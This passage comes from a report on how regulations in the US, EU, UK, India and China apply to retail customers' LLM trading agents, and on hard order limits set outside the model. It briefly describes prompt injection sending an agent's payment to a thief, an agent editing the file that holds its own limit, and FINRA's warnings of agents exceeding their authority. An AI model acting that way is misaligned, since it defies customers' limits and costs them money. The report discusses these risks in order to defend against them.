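The broker must also reject orders that appear to be mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate another order. If the agent means to buy 25 shares at $40, a check could catch a limit price of $400 or an order for 25,000 shares. It might also catch an agent that sends the same order five times in a minute because its software failed to record the broker's reply. If the agent repeats the order only once a day, each one looks like a new decision. These checks also can't detect that the agent chose to buy because it misread a $40 million contract as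 $400 million, since the order would still be for 25 shares at $40.

Other controls enforce trading rules. The broker must block orders for shares the customer may not trade and orders that break a rule it can check in advance, such as those sent during a trading halt. Its surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades. The broker must also restrict its trading systems to "persons and accounts" it has approved. An AI agent is not a person, and the customer's account is already approved, so the rule's wording doesn't clearly require the broker to approve each model the customer connects.

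All these controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The broker can use another company's software if that company is independent of the customer, but only the broker may adjust the limits during the day. It can delegate some regulatory checks, but no financial ones, to another registered broker that knows the customer better, and it remains responsible for all the checks. According to SEC staff, the software must reject a bad order before it enters the market, so letting the order through and cancelling it quickly isn't enough. This is the US rule closest to financial gating, because neither the customer's prompt nor her agent can raise the limit.

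At least once a year, the broker must review whether the controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

However, the rule doesn't apply to a broker that reaches the market only through another broker. The second broker can set one credit limit for the first broker as a whole, instead of one for each of its customers. Retail brokers often send orders to other trading firms, so the rule alone doesn't guarantee that anyone has set a limit for the customer with $10,000. Her broker will presumably still check that she can pay, because it could lose money if she can't.

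### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of a software error. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a program called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted.

Knight wrote new code for its order router to prepare for a new trading program at the New York Stock Exchange. The router divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician installed the code on seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the eighth.

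When the market opened, the switch turned on Power Peg on that eighth server. Power Peg had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete. But Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the program, so the server kept sending orders. Another part of Knight's system detected that the customers' orders were complete but didn't pass this on to the router. An LLM agent can similarly repeat a purchase if its notes omit that it already completed it.

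In about 45 minutes, a fault at Knight turned 212 small customer orders into four million trades and lost the firm an average of roughly $10 million a minute. Knight was left with unintended positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold short. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

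Knight had several chances to notice the problem. Before the market opened, its systems sent 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error, but staff didn't normally read such emails. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to any software that could stop orders. The main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades, gave no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made those servers run Power Peg too.

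Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. The table matches the main failures to the duties in Rule 15c3-5.

| What the SEC found | Duty breached |
|---|---|
| The router had no adequate check on the orders it sent out | Reject erroneous orders |
| No firm-wide limit could stop orders automatically | Enforce preset capital thresholds |
| Knight had no second check of new code, no plan for such incidents and an incomplete description of its controls | Maintain and document a system of controls |
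| Reviews didn't consider that the router might malfunction | Review the controls regularly |
| The chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that it complied | Certify compliance every year |

The SEC also found that Knight had broken short-selling rules. Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3 percent of what it had already lost from the error. The SEC called the case its first under the market access rule (SEC 2013).

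A dollar limit connected to the router could have stopped the orders before anyone understood the bug. Such a limit matters even more for a language model, because its developers may need much longer to work out why it made a trade, if they can at all.

### What FINRA adds

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees US brokers, also requires them to have written procedures and a supervisory system reasonably designed to keep their staff within the law (Rule 3110). In *Algorithmic Trading*, FINRA applies this rule to firms that use trading algorithms, but accepts that no reasonable program will prevent every failure. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 15-09* (2015) gives guidance on assessing risks, developing and testing code, running trading systems, and compliance.

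A FINRA rule that the SEC approved in 2016 also requires some people at brokers to register as securities traders, which involves an exam and continuing education. It covers those primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic strategy, and those who supervise that work day to day. According to The Hedge Fund Journal's *New FINRA Registration Requirement*, the rule was aimed at people with knowledge of, and responsibility for, both the strategy and its technical implementation.

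With an LLM agent, a customer may supply the strategy by writing "Trade on news and social media", while engineers at an AI company build the model that carries it out. Neither the customer nor these engineers have to register, because they don't work for the broker. The broker's own engineers might have to register if they design an in-app agent, but they may know nothing about the strategy a customer will give it.

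Brokers also report orders, changes, cancellations and trades to the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that regulators use to follow an order from the customer to the final trade. It would help an investigator establish when and at what price the agent sold 25 shares of the pump maker. But the database doesn't record the agent's reasoning, so the investigator would have to look elsewhere for the false post the agent had read or the prompt it was following.

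FINRA's annual oversight report of December 2025 confirmed that existing rules still apply when firms use generative AI (Young, 2026, *AI In The Crosshairs*). The report recommends thorough testing and continued monitoring of prompts, responses and outputs. In January 2026 FINRA added that agents might exceed their authority and that their multi-step reasoning can be difficult to reconstruct (Sheppard Mullin, 2026, *FINRA Highlights Supervisory Risks And Use Cases For Agentic AI*).

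That advice is sensible for a broker that runs its own agent. But if a customer connects an outside agent, the broker usually doesn't receive the prompt or the model's full response, so it can't monitor them.

### Testing, limits and kill functions in the EU

MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer decides things such as whether to place an order, when, at what price or for how many shares, with little or no human involvement. Software that only chooses where to send an order doesn't count. An LLM agent trading unattended clearly fits the definition, but it is less clear whether an agent does when a person approves each trade.

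Article 17 of the EU's MiFID II directive requires investment firms that use algorithmic trading to have resilient systems, trading limits and controls against erroneous orders. They must also notify their national regulator and the exchanges they trade on. A technical standard, Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which lawyers usually call RTS 6, sets out the details.

Before a firm uses a new algorithm or substantially updates an old one, it must test the algorithm away from the live market. The tests must show that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it still works under stress. Someone designated by senior management must then authorize its use. When the firm puts the algorithm into live trading, it must limit the number of securities the algorithm trades, the size and price of its orders, its positions, and the number of exchanges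 it uses.

Every order must pass checks on its price, value and number of shares, and the firm must limit how many messages its systems send. If a strategy repeats itself a set number of times, the system must also shut down until a member of staff turns it back on. A control like this could have stopped Knight's router and could stop an LLM agent that keeps submitting the same order.

Staff must monitor trading in real time, with alerts appearing within five seconds of a problem. The firm also needs a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its open orders. Once a year it must assess its systems and controls, including stress tests with twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months. Risk staff write a report on the assessment, internal auditors check it, and senior management approves it.

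The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, issued new guidance on these rules in February 2026. ESMA (2026) focused on areas where national practice had diverged, including pre-trade checks, testing and outsourcing, and also addressed AI. The law firm CMS notes in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* that the guidance isn't binding, but advises companies to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect.

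The guidance grew out of a review that followed a 2022 flash crash in Nordic shares, according to Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*. A trader at Citigroup in London had meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's systems blocked $255 billion of it and passed the rest to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. The trader had dismissed a pop-up containing hundreds of warnings without having to read them all.

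ESMA's guidance covers hard and soft blocks. A soft block is a warning that the user can override, like the one in the Citigroup case, while a hard block rejects the order. If an LLM agent can answer the warning itself, a soft block offers very little protection.

Article 17 does not bind a private customer who invests her own money, because she isn't an investment firm. Firms have extra duties towards clients with "direct electronic access" to an exchange, such as checking their suitability and limiting their trading. But trading through an ordinary brokerage app usually doesn't count as direct electronic access, because the customer can't control the exact fraction of a second at which her order enters the market.

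How the rules apply is less clear when the broker supplies the agent. The broker's software then decides when and how much to trade, which looks like algorithmic trading by the broker. The broker could argue that it is only carrying out a strategy the customer chose, but that argument seems weak when her instruction is as vague as "Trade on news and social media".

### The UK's review of trading firms

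The UK kept RTS 6 after leaving the EU, so its requirements are similar. In August 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial markets, published *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*, a review of how ten principal trading firms were following these requirements. Such firms trade with their own money and often supply much of the buying and selling in a market. The FCA also looked for good practice, but it made no new rules.

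The weaknesses were fairly basic. Reed Smith's *FCA multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* lists incomplete or outdated documents, inconsistent test records, and confusion about who was responsible for certain controls. Technical knowledge in compliance teams varied, and some firms had put too few resources into surveillance. According to Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls*, some firms had no formal procedure for investigating market abuse alerts. The FCA later disclosed that it had used attestations with two of the firms to make sure they improved.

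Algorithmic trading is the main business of these ten firms, and they control their own code. If some of them struggle to keep proper test records, a retail broker will find it much harder to do so for thousands of customers who can rewrite their agents' instructions at any time. Ten firms are a small sample, though, and none of them is a retail broker.

### Customers' own programs in India and China

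India has rules specifically for retail customers who automate their trading. *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), a circular from India's securities regulator, SEBI, covers programs that place orders through a broker's API, the broker's connection for outside software. SEBI postponed the start several times before applying the rules to all brokers from April 2026.

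Customers who write their own programs must register them with the exchange, through their broker, only if the programs exceed a set order rate, which Tradejini's *What SEBI's New Algo Trading Rules Mean For You* gives as 10 orders per second on each exchange. A customer may share a registered program with a spouse, dependent children and dependent parents, but not with other investors. When a company provides an algorithm through a broker's API, the algorithm's orders must carry an exchange-issued identifier so the exchange can trace them.

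The threshold of 10 orders per second suits simple programs that save their owners some typing. *Explaining the latest SEBI algo trading regulations*, by the Indian broker Zerodha, notes that the rules are based on the assumption that most retail automation is of this kind. An LLM agent that trades once a day would never come close to the threshold, even if it had complete freedom to choose the trades.

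The threshold also does not prevent herding. If 400 customers run similar agents and each agent sends one sell order in the same second, the market receives 400 sell orders, but no customer has exceeded the threshold.

Companies that sell algorithms face stricter rules. SEBI treats an algorithm as a black box if customers can't see how it works. The provider must then register as a research analyst, keep a detailed report on each strategy, and register the algorithm again if its logic changes. A language model that picks shares would probably be a black box, but it is unclear what counts as a change of logic when the agent makes a new plan every morning.

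China's rules depend less on speed. Since October 2024, investors whose programs automatically generate or send orders have had to report this before they start trading. A broker's customer would have to report an LLM agent even if it traded once a week. The customer reports to the broker, which checks the information and passes it to the exchange. The report covers the account, the source of the money, any borrowing, the type of strategy and the software. Stricter rules apply to accounts that place or cancel at least 300 orders in a second or 20,000 in a day.

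### When the code stays the same but the behavior changes

Many of these rules assume that a program's behavior changes only when somebody changes its code. The firm can then test the new version, record who approved it and leave it alone until the next update. Even Knight's failure fits this model, because a second technician could have found the wrong code on one server.

An LLM agent can change without any change to the broker's code. The AI company may update the model, or the customer may switch to a different one or add a sentence to the prompt. The agent may also write a note today that affects what it buys tomorrow.

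The effect can still be large. In Wang and Saxena's headline experiments, DeepSeek kept its shares when the prompt described a buy-and-hold saver. RTS 6 requires new tests after a "substantial update" to an algorithm or strategy, and a change this big seems to qualify. If so, a customer could trigger new tests by typing one sentence.

Even without such changes, a few tests prove little because the model's answers vary. Suppose an agent passes n independent tests without making a certain mistake. A common approximation for the highest error rate that is still plausible, at 95 percent confidence, is:

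highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 300 tests without a mistake, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1 percent. At that rate, 150,000 agents each making one decision a day would make about 1,500 mistakes daily. Lowering that upper limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tests without a mistake, and the results would apply only to that model, that prompt and similar news. The firm couldn't assume that the results still held after a model update.

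The required stress tests double the number of messages to check whether a system can cope with heavy traffic, but they don't show whether the agent will sell everything after reading an invented report of an SEC investigation.

Firms have used machine-learning models under these rules for years, so unpredictable software isn't entirely new. They can keep a model fixed, test each new version, and restrict what it may trade. A broker offering in-app agents could do much of this too, by keeping each customer on a tested version of the model and recording every change to the customer's prompt, but it couldn't test every instruction a customer might write. If a customer uses an outside agent, the broker may not know which model is making the decisions.

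Limits on orders avoid most of these difficulties. A cap of $1,000 per order works the same way even if the agent's behavior has changed since it was tested, for example after a model update. The broker can test the cap with a few orders just below and just above $1,000. However, the cap doesn't block unwise purchases below the limit, such as one for $900.

### Which duties cover a retail customer's agent?

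| Duty | Who bears it | Does it cover a retail customer's agent? |
|---|---|---|
| US: preset credit limits and rejection of erroneous orders | Broker with market access | Yes, through its orders, but the credit limit may apply to the retail broker as a whole |
| US: annual review and certification | Broker with market access and its chief executive | Only the broker's controls, not the agent itself |
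| US: supervision under Rule 3110 | Broker | More clearly if the broker supplies the agent |
| US: registration of algorithm designers | People who work for a broker | Not the customer or the AI company; possibly the broker's engineers |
| US: audit-trail reporting | Broker | Yes for its orders, but not its prompt or reasoning |
| EU and UK: testing and annual self-assessment | Investment firm that trades algorithmically | Not if the customer runs the agent; unclear if the broker supplies it |
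| EU and UK: pre-trade limits, real-time monitoring and kill function | Investment firm that trades algorithmically | Not directly if the customer runs the agent; unclear if the broker supplies it |
| India: registration of a customer's own program | Customer, through her broker | Only above 10 orders per second |
| India: tagging of orders from an algorithm provider | Broker, using the exchange's identifier | Yes, if a company provides the agent through a broker's API |
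| China: reporting before trading | Customer, through her broker | Yes, if the agent generates or sends orders automatically |

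## Who is responsible when a customer's own agent trades?

If a US customer connects an outside agent to her brokerage account and the agent loses money by mistake, she will probably bear the loss. She has a better case if the broker supplied the agent, but no US court or arbitrator appears to have publicly decided either kind of dispute. Pan notes in an Epoch Times article that no single federal law divides liability for an AI agent's damage among its user, the company that deploys it and the developer. Older laws on contracts, brokers, advisers and payments apply instead, and their drafters had human decision-makers in mind.

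### The four parties

A trade may involve an agent provider and a model developer as well as the customer and her broker. The agent provider supplies the software that turns a model's text into actions, and the model developer trains the model. One company can have two of these roles, as Anthropic does when a customer connects Claude.

| Party | With an outside agent | With Robinhood's in-app agent | Main legal question |
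|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Connects the agent and instructs it | Sets up the agent and instructs it | Is every order her own? |
| Broker | Robinhood | Robinhood | Has it recommended anything? |
| Agent provider | The company behind the connected program, such as Cursor | Robinhood | Must it register as an adviser or broker? |
| Model developer | For example, Anthropic | OpenAI or Anthropic | Does it owe the customer anything? |

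### Is the order the customer's own?

According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, "all investment decisions are yours" when an agent places the orders, and the customer assumes all risk for the agent's trades. A customer who opens the account authorizes outside agents to trade for her. Robinhood states that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" these agents.

It is reasonable to hold the customer responsible for an outside agent's trades. She chose the agent, wrote its instructions and could have insisted on approving each trade. The stranger who sold her the shares also needs to rely on the sale. Nearly every US state has a law that lets a program bind its user to a contract nobody reviewed, so she normally can't return the shares on the grounds that her agent misunderstood her.

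But the disclaimers have limits. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), by lawyers at Husch Blackwell, says the "all risk" wording suggests that the customer answers even for the agent's regulatory or criminal violations. A contract between her and Robinhood can't bind a prosecutor, however. US securities law also voids any term in which a customer waives her broker's duties under that law. The disclaimers therefore protect the broker best where it has no such duty.

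### When does a suggestion become a recommendation?

Regulation Best Interest, an SEC rule in force since 2020, requires a broker to act in a retail customer's best interest when it recommends a trade or an investment strategy. The broker must weigh the risks and costs for that customer, and disclose and manage its own conflicts of interest. The duty doesn't apply to trades that customers choose themselves. To decide whether a message is a recommendation, the SEC considers whether it could reasonably be seen as a "call to action" and would influence someone to trade a particular security. The more closely the message is tailored to one customer, the more likely it is to be a recommendation.

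When a customer uses an outside agent, the broker usually hasn't suggested anything. The idea of buying the pump maker came from somebody else's software, and the broker received only an order for 25 shares.

The in-app agent is a harder case because Robinhood selects the models and builds the tools. Employees who tested the agent before its release had to accept Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, which states that the agent gives no investment advice or recommendations. The agreement attributes the output to the outside model and the strategy to the user. The terms for customers may differ.

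That argument works well for "Buy $200 of Ford stock", since the customer has made the decision. It is much weaker if she says "Trade on news and social media" and the agent looks at her portfolio and picks a company she has never heard of. If a broker's employee phoned her with the same idea, it would be a recommendation. Asking her to approve the order doesn't fully remove that problem for the broker, because customers also approve trades that human brokers recommend.

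Better Markets (2026), a US group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, wants Regulation Best Interest to apply in full when an AI system originates or shapes a recommendation. In 2023 the SEC proposed going further by requiring brokers and advisers to eliminate or neutralize conflicts of interest in technology that predicts or guides investors' behavior. For example, a broker that earns money from each trade might prefer an agent that trades often. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, before the retail agents launched. The rule might have restrained an agent that a broker designed to overtrade, but it wouldn't have helped a customer whose agent made a mistake that wasn't caused by a conflict of interest.

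### When must a provider register?

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers anyone in the business of advising others about securities for pay. Advisers generally have to register with the SEC or a state and owe their clients a fiduciary duty, meaning they must put the client's interests first. The Act excludes publishers of impersonal advice and brokers whose advice is incidental to their brokerage work and earns them no special payment.

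The developer of a general-purpose model can argue that it sells text on every subject and is not in the business of investment advice. That argument is much weaker for a company that sells an "AI trader" and lets it pick shares for each customer's account. A broker with an in-app agent may also be acting as an adviser if the agent's discretion counts as the broker's, because the SEC said in 2019 that unlimited discretion over a customer's account is not incidental to brokerage.

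A "broker" is anyone in the business of carrying out securities transactions for others. The lawyers writing on LexBlog think this definition is especially hard to apply to a company that also creates the route its software's orders take to the market. They think the SEC may decide case by case, through enforcement, which of the developer, the platform or the firm licensing the tool is the adviser. They compare this to the years of litigation over whether developers of cryptocurrency protocols are responsible for what people do with those protocols.

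SEC officials have acknowledged the problem but not resolved it. In February 2026 Brian Daly, who directs the agency's investment management division, said it was still an open question whether AI tools could count as investment advice or require registration, according to Vigilant's *SEC Director of IM Discusses AI in Investment Management* (2026). In October the division's director told advisers not to "wait for regulators to hold your hands", Jarvis (2026) reported for Law360.

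A provider's failure to register gives a customer only limited help in getting her money back. In 1979 the US Supreme Court held that clients can use the Advisers Act to cancel an unlawful advisory contract and recover what they paid the adviser, but can't sue under it for damages. A customer who paid an unregistered provider $20 a month could recover those fees, but would need another legal basis, such as state law, to claim her trading losses.

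### Does an agent's payment count as authorized?

Robinhood customers can link an agent to a virtual credit card, set a spending ceiling and decide whether to approve each purchase, according to InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading*. Under US credit card rules, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorized use. But use is unauthorized only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. If a customer asks for an $8 monthly news feed and her agent buys an $800 annual plan, she may get a refund from the seller, but she will struggle to argue that the purchase was unauthorized, because she gave the agent the card.

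Regulation E, which covers debit cards and bank transfers, leads to a similar result. If a customer gives somebody the means of access and that person goes beyond her instructions, the transfer still counts as authorized unless she had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. Regulation E also excludes transfers whose main purpose is to buy or sell securities through a regulated broker, so it wouldn't cover a trading loss.

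Liability is harder to assign when prompt injection causes the payment. If a hidden instruction makes the agent send $500 to a thief, the bank can argue that the customer gave the agent access. She can reply that the thief initiated the transfer, and that software isn't a "person" to whom she could have given authority. Both arguments are plausible, and there appears to be no published ruling on which is right. Lawyers at Pinsent Masons say UK law is also unclear about whether the consumer, the AI developer, the payment company or the merchant is liable when an agent's payment goes wrong.

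### Thirteen questions for the SEC

The 13 questions that Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent to SEC chair Paul Atkins on 23 June 2026 cover many of these issues. The letter released by the Office of Rep. Bill Foster (2026) has seven signatories, although Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026) counts eight. It asks, among other things:

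- whether the SEC consulted the brokers and AI companies before launch, or gave any of them formal approval;
- whether it has required or recommended safeguards such as limits on funding, positions and order sizes;
- whether a broker's duties shrink when the customer uses a third-party agent;
- what liability AI developers bear, and when an agent or its developer must register;
- whether the SEC has assessed the risks of herding, prompt injection and social media rumors;
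- whether it needs new powers from Congress.

The lawmakers asked for written answers by 31 July and urged the SEC to revisit the issues in its withdrawn 2023 proposal. The SEC does not appear to have replied publicly. A blogger at elmerdata.ai (2026), in *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, had found no reply by 13 August, but noted that agencies often answer the minority party late, privately or never. In July, the SEC chair's *Statement by Chair Atkins on the 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) covered cryptocurrency, public companies and private markets but did not mention agentic trading.

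The closest thing to an answer came before the letter, in a May speech, *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*. Atkins (2026) said firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy". He was giving his own views, not announcing a rule. As elmerdata.ai argues, the principle fits a broker that supplies its own agent, but it is unclear who "deployed" an outside agent. The broker provided the account, another company provided the agent, and the customer connected them.

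Better Markets' proposal has the same difficulty. In its August response to a separate request from the committee's senior Democrat, Maxine Waters, Better Markets argued that the institution deploying an AI system should be responsible to the harmed customer first. The institution could then recover money from the vendor or developer that introduced the defect. The customer wouldn't have to prove which company's software had failed, something she could rarely do.

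Better Markets cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for its customer-service chatbot's mistake and rejected the argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The ruling doesn't bind US courts. Air Canada had put the chatbot on its own website, which makes the case a better precedent for an agent in a broker's app than for one the customer brings. If brokers had to pay for mistakes by agents they can't inspect, many would probably stop allowing outside agents.

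### FINRA and the FCA

FINRA has said more about agents than the SEC, but mostly about those that brokers use in their own business. FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report, describes its rules as "technologically neutral", which means a broker has the same duties whether a person or a program does the work. Besides agents that exceed their authority or leave reasoning nobody can follow, the report warns of agents that:

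- act without human approval;
- misuse sensitive data;
- lack specialist knowledge;
- pursue badly designed rewards that harm investors or markets.

It suggests that firms consider where a person should oversee an agent, and how to track and restrict its actions. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a post by Ruppert, lists trade-execution agents among the types that firms are beginning to explore. Ruppert is a senior FINRA official, but his post creates no new requirements. Technology-neutral rules clearly help a customer whose broker runs the agent, but they don't decide whether a broker must supervise an agent that the customer has chosen.

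The UK's FCA addressed customers' own agents more directly in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (November 2026), which covers regulated firms, technology providers and social media platforms. According to The Paypers, firms should work out how to recognize an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. They should also plan how to help the customer if something goes wrong, and consider whether to accept payment instructions from an agent.

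The FCA also warned that calling a business a technology provider doesn't remove the need for authorization, the UK's license to carry out regulated financial activities. A company may need it if its agent gives financial advice, arranges credit or makes payments. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that FCA chief executive Nikhil Rathi told a parliamentary committee in October that tools giving only general information currently fall outside regulation. He thought the boundary might eventually have to move.

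A regulated firm and its senior managers are responsible for the systems the firm uses, even if another company built them. The FCA can respond to breaches with fines, bans on individuals, public censure and prosecution, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*. The guidance gives firms a good list of problems to solve before they let outside agents in, but it doesn't cover who pays when a customer's own agent makes a mistake.

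### Knowing the agent, or keeping it out

"Know your customer" rules already require brokers to verify their customers' identities. In October 2026 the chair of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, raised the idea of "know your agent" checks. According to Addleshaw Goddard, a review for the UK's FCA discussed a similar idea, giving each agent a verifiable identity so that a firm could tell who is acting, for whom and with what authority.

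Such checks could settle some disputes about whether the customer authorized an agent to trade. They would do little about errors, because an agent with a verified identity can still misread an instruction.

Some large firms refuse outside agents that act as if they were the customer. Charles Schwab, a broker with $13.3 trillion in client assets, blocks unauthorized agents that try to log in with a client's credentials. Pan reports that it plans to offer a controlled MCP connection instead, which might let an outside model read balances and research but not move money. JPMorgan Chase also restricts which outside agents can access its systems. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, warned that customers who give such agents access to their accounts should understand that "there's a liability transfer".

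Dimon's warning and Robinhood's disclaimers both place the risk on the customer, although Robinhood invites customers to use outside agents. Stricter firms limit customers' choices, which also leaves them fewer ways to lose money.

### A $3,000 mistake

Suppose the customer with $10,000 tells her agent, "Put no more than $1,000 at a time into any one company." She means it should never hold more than $1,000 of one company's shares, but the agent applies the limit to each order separately. It decides to buy the pump maker's shares, and buys 25 at $40 every morning for ten days, until the whole account is in one company. The company announces terrible results overnight, and the shares open at $28. Her plan to sell at $36 doesn't help, because the price is already below that when trading opens.

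She has lost $3,000 on 250 shares. If the agent had followed her instruction, she would have held 25 shares and lost $300, so the mistake cost her $2,700, which is the most she could reasonably claim. There was no obvious reason for the broker's automatic checks to stop any of the orders, since each was small and she had the cash.

If she connected an outside agent, her claim against the broker is weak, because the broker received ten valid orders from software she had authorized and carried them out correctly. Her claim would be much stronger if the broker offered a limit per company, she had set it at $1,000, and the broker's software had failed to enforce it, because the mistake would then be the broker's.

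Her claim is stronger if the broker supplied the agent. She could argue that the broker failed to follow her instruction. She could also argue that the agent's choices were recommendations, and that putting her whole account into one mid-sized company was not in her best interest. Regulation Best Interest gives her no new right to sue, but an arbitrator could use it to judge whether the broker had been careless. The broker would answer that she directed the strategy, and that "at a time" could mean "per order", which may hurt her claim more than any disclaimer.

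It would also matter if she had left approvals on, because she would then have confirmed all ten purchases herself. Even with approvals off, the broker could argue that her account showed the growing position and that she should have stopped the agent after the second order. Under the agreement for Robinhood's employee testers, switching the agent off doesn't cancel orders it has already sent.

A claim against the provider of an outside agent would depend on the provider's contract and advertising. Software companies commonly exclude investment losses and cap their liability at roughly what the customer paid them. A provider that promised that its agent would always obey spending limits would be easier to sue than one that made no such promise.

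The customer would find it hardest to hold the model developer liable. US courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses when the parties have no contract or other special relationship. The customer would also have to show that the model caused the error, rather than her wording or the software around the model. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make some developers liable for their agents' actions, but Pan describes it as aimed at hacking, so it wouldn't cover a misread trading instruction.

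A lack of evidence could be as much of an obstacle for the customer as the law. During the employee test, Robinhood logged the prompts, the agent's output and its actions. If it does the same for customers, the log would include what she wrote and how the agent interpreted it. If she used an outside agent, the broker may have only the ten orders, and she would need to get the rest from her own computer or the agent's provider.

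The employee agreement sends disputes to arbitration under Robinhood's ordinary customer agreement, so a customer would probably have to take her claim there instead of to court. A single arbitrator usually decides a claim this small from written submissions. Arbitrators normally don't have to explain their awards, so even if she recovered the full $2,700, the next customer with the same problem might not learn why. The award also wouldn't bind anyone in later cases.

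## How can orders, borrowing and payments be limited outside the model?

A customer who wants her agent to hold no more than $1,500 of any one company's stock can write that in the prompt, or she can have ordinary software reject any order that would take a holding above that amount. Only the second is a hard limit, meaning a numerical cap that software enforces outside the model. The model works out its next order from the prompt, the news, its notes and the account record, so it may misread a limit written in the prompt, overlook it among weeks of old notes, or apply it to a wrong record of what the account holds.

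Prompts influence agents, as Wang's rule about holding 30 percent cash showed, but an agent that trades daily has many chances to break a limit. If it makes one decision each trading day, obeys its limit 99.9 percent of the time, and its failures are independent, it has a 22 percent chance of breaking the limit at least once in a 250-day trading year (1 − 0.999^250).

### What published designs leave to the model

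Wang and Saxena looked for controls outside the model in 15 published designs for trading agents. None describes a way to stop trading without waiting for a language model's answer. Six describe a way to contain losses, such as a more cautious mode after a bad run, but none of the six describes a rule that software always enforces.

A paper may omit a control that the running system has, so the review also covered the code that seven of the 15 teams had released. None of the releases enforces a stop-loss, a position cap or a drawdown limit outside the model. In TradingAgents, the stop-loss is a field that the model fills in when it writes its report. FinAgent's code contains a stop-loss strategy but never runs it. QuantAgent's paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but the released code has neither.

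A language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did much of this audit, in three separate runs per project. The runs agreed on 56 of 63 ratings, and a text search confirmed that none of the releases contains code for sending orders to a broker. These are research prototypes that print decisions or run backtests, so their developers had little need for order limits. They become dangerous when somebody connects one to a brokerage account. Some people have probably tried this with TradingAgents, since it had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub by October 2026.

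The audit also gives a reason to keep the limit off the computer that runs the agent. By default, ContestTrade and FinRobot run model-written code directly on the user's computer. Such an agent might edit the file that contains its limit, by mistake or because of a hidden instruction. When a download fails, FinRobot can also reveal a data service's secret access key to the model. If a brokerage account's key were revealed in the same way, the agent could send orders straight to the broker and bypass any check on the user's computer.

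### The path of a request

If the agent asks to buy 25 shares of the pump maker at $40, the broker first needs to know whose agent it is. FinAgent Orchestration's *Live Trading with Robinhood*, a guide to a research platform for trading agents, describes how a customer signs in on Robinhood's own site, approves access and returns to the platform. In this kind of connection, the broker gives the agent's software a token, a secret code that stands for her permission. The agent doesn't need her password, and the broker can cancel the token without affecting her login.

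The token comes with a permission scope, a list of what the agent may do. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* listed ten tools in the first version. They let an outside agent read accounts, positions, orders and prices, look up companies, and simulate, place or cancel an order. None could move money out of the account, so an agent could not have used them to obey a hidden instruction to send the balance to a stranger.

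An outside agent can trade only in its dedicated account, but it can see the account numbers, balances, positions and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. An agent that manages $10,000 doesn't need most of this information, and restricting what it can see would reduce what it could leak.

The next control is the pre-trade check, an automatic test that an order must pass before it reaches the market. For an order of 25 shares at $40, for example, the software adds $1,000 to the value of what the account already holds and compares the total with the limit. It should take the holdings from the broker's record, not the agent's notes. In Yan and colleagues' tests, one agent kept buying a stock because it always saw a holding of zero, and a cap calculated from the real account would have stopped it. The software must also reserve the money as soon as an order passes. Otherwise,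 two $1,000 orders that arrive together could both pass when only $1,000 remains.

Robinhood's simulation tool returns warnings about an order, but a separate tool places the order, so an agent can apparently ignore the warnings or skip the simulation. A hard limit has to be part of the tool that places the order. FinAgent Orchestration instead puts a control between the agent and the broker. With the server's default settings, a live run does everything except send the orders. Whoever runs the server has to turn on order sending, and a request from the model can't turn it on.

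The broker then runs its own checks, some of which the law requires, and sends the order to be filled. The broker is usually the best place for a hard limit because every order passes through it, whichever agent or computer sent the order. A cap in the customer's own software covers only the agents that use that software.

Finally, a log should record the request, the limits that applied, the result and the broker's reply. It should also include rejected orders, since several rejections in a row may be the first sign of a faulty agent. According to Finder, a comparison site that earns money from featured partners, Robinhood's support staff can compare what a customer asked her agent to do with what it did. With an outside agent, staff can check its actions only against the instructions that reach Robinhood.

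### Limits on orders

The limits in this example are illustrative and are not any broker's defaults. Our customer caps each order at $500 and her holding in any one company at $1,500. To buy $3,000 of the pump maker's shares, the agent sends six orders of $500.

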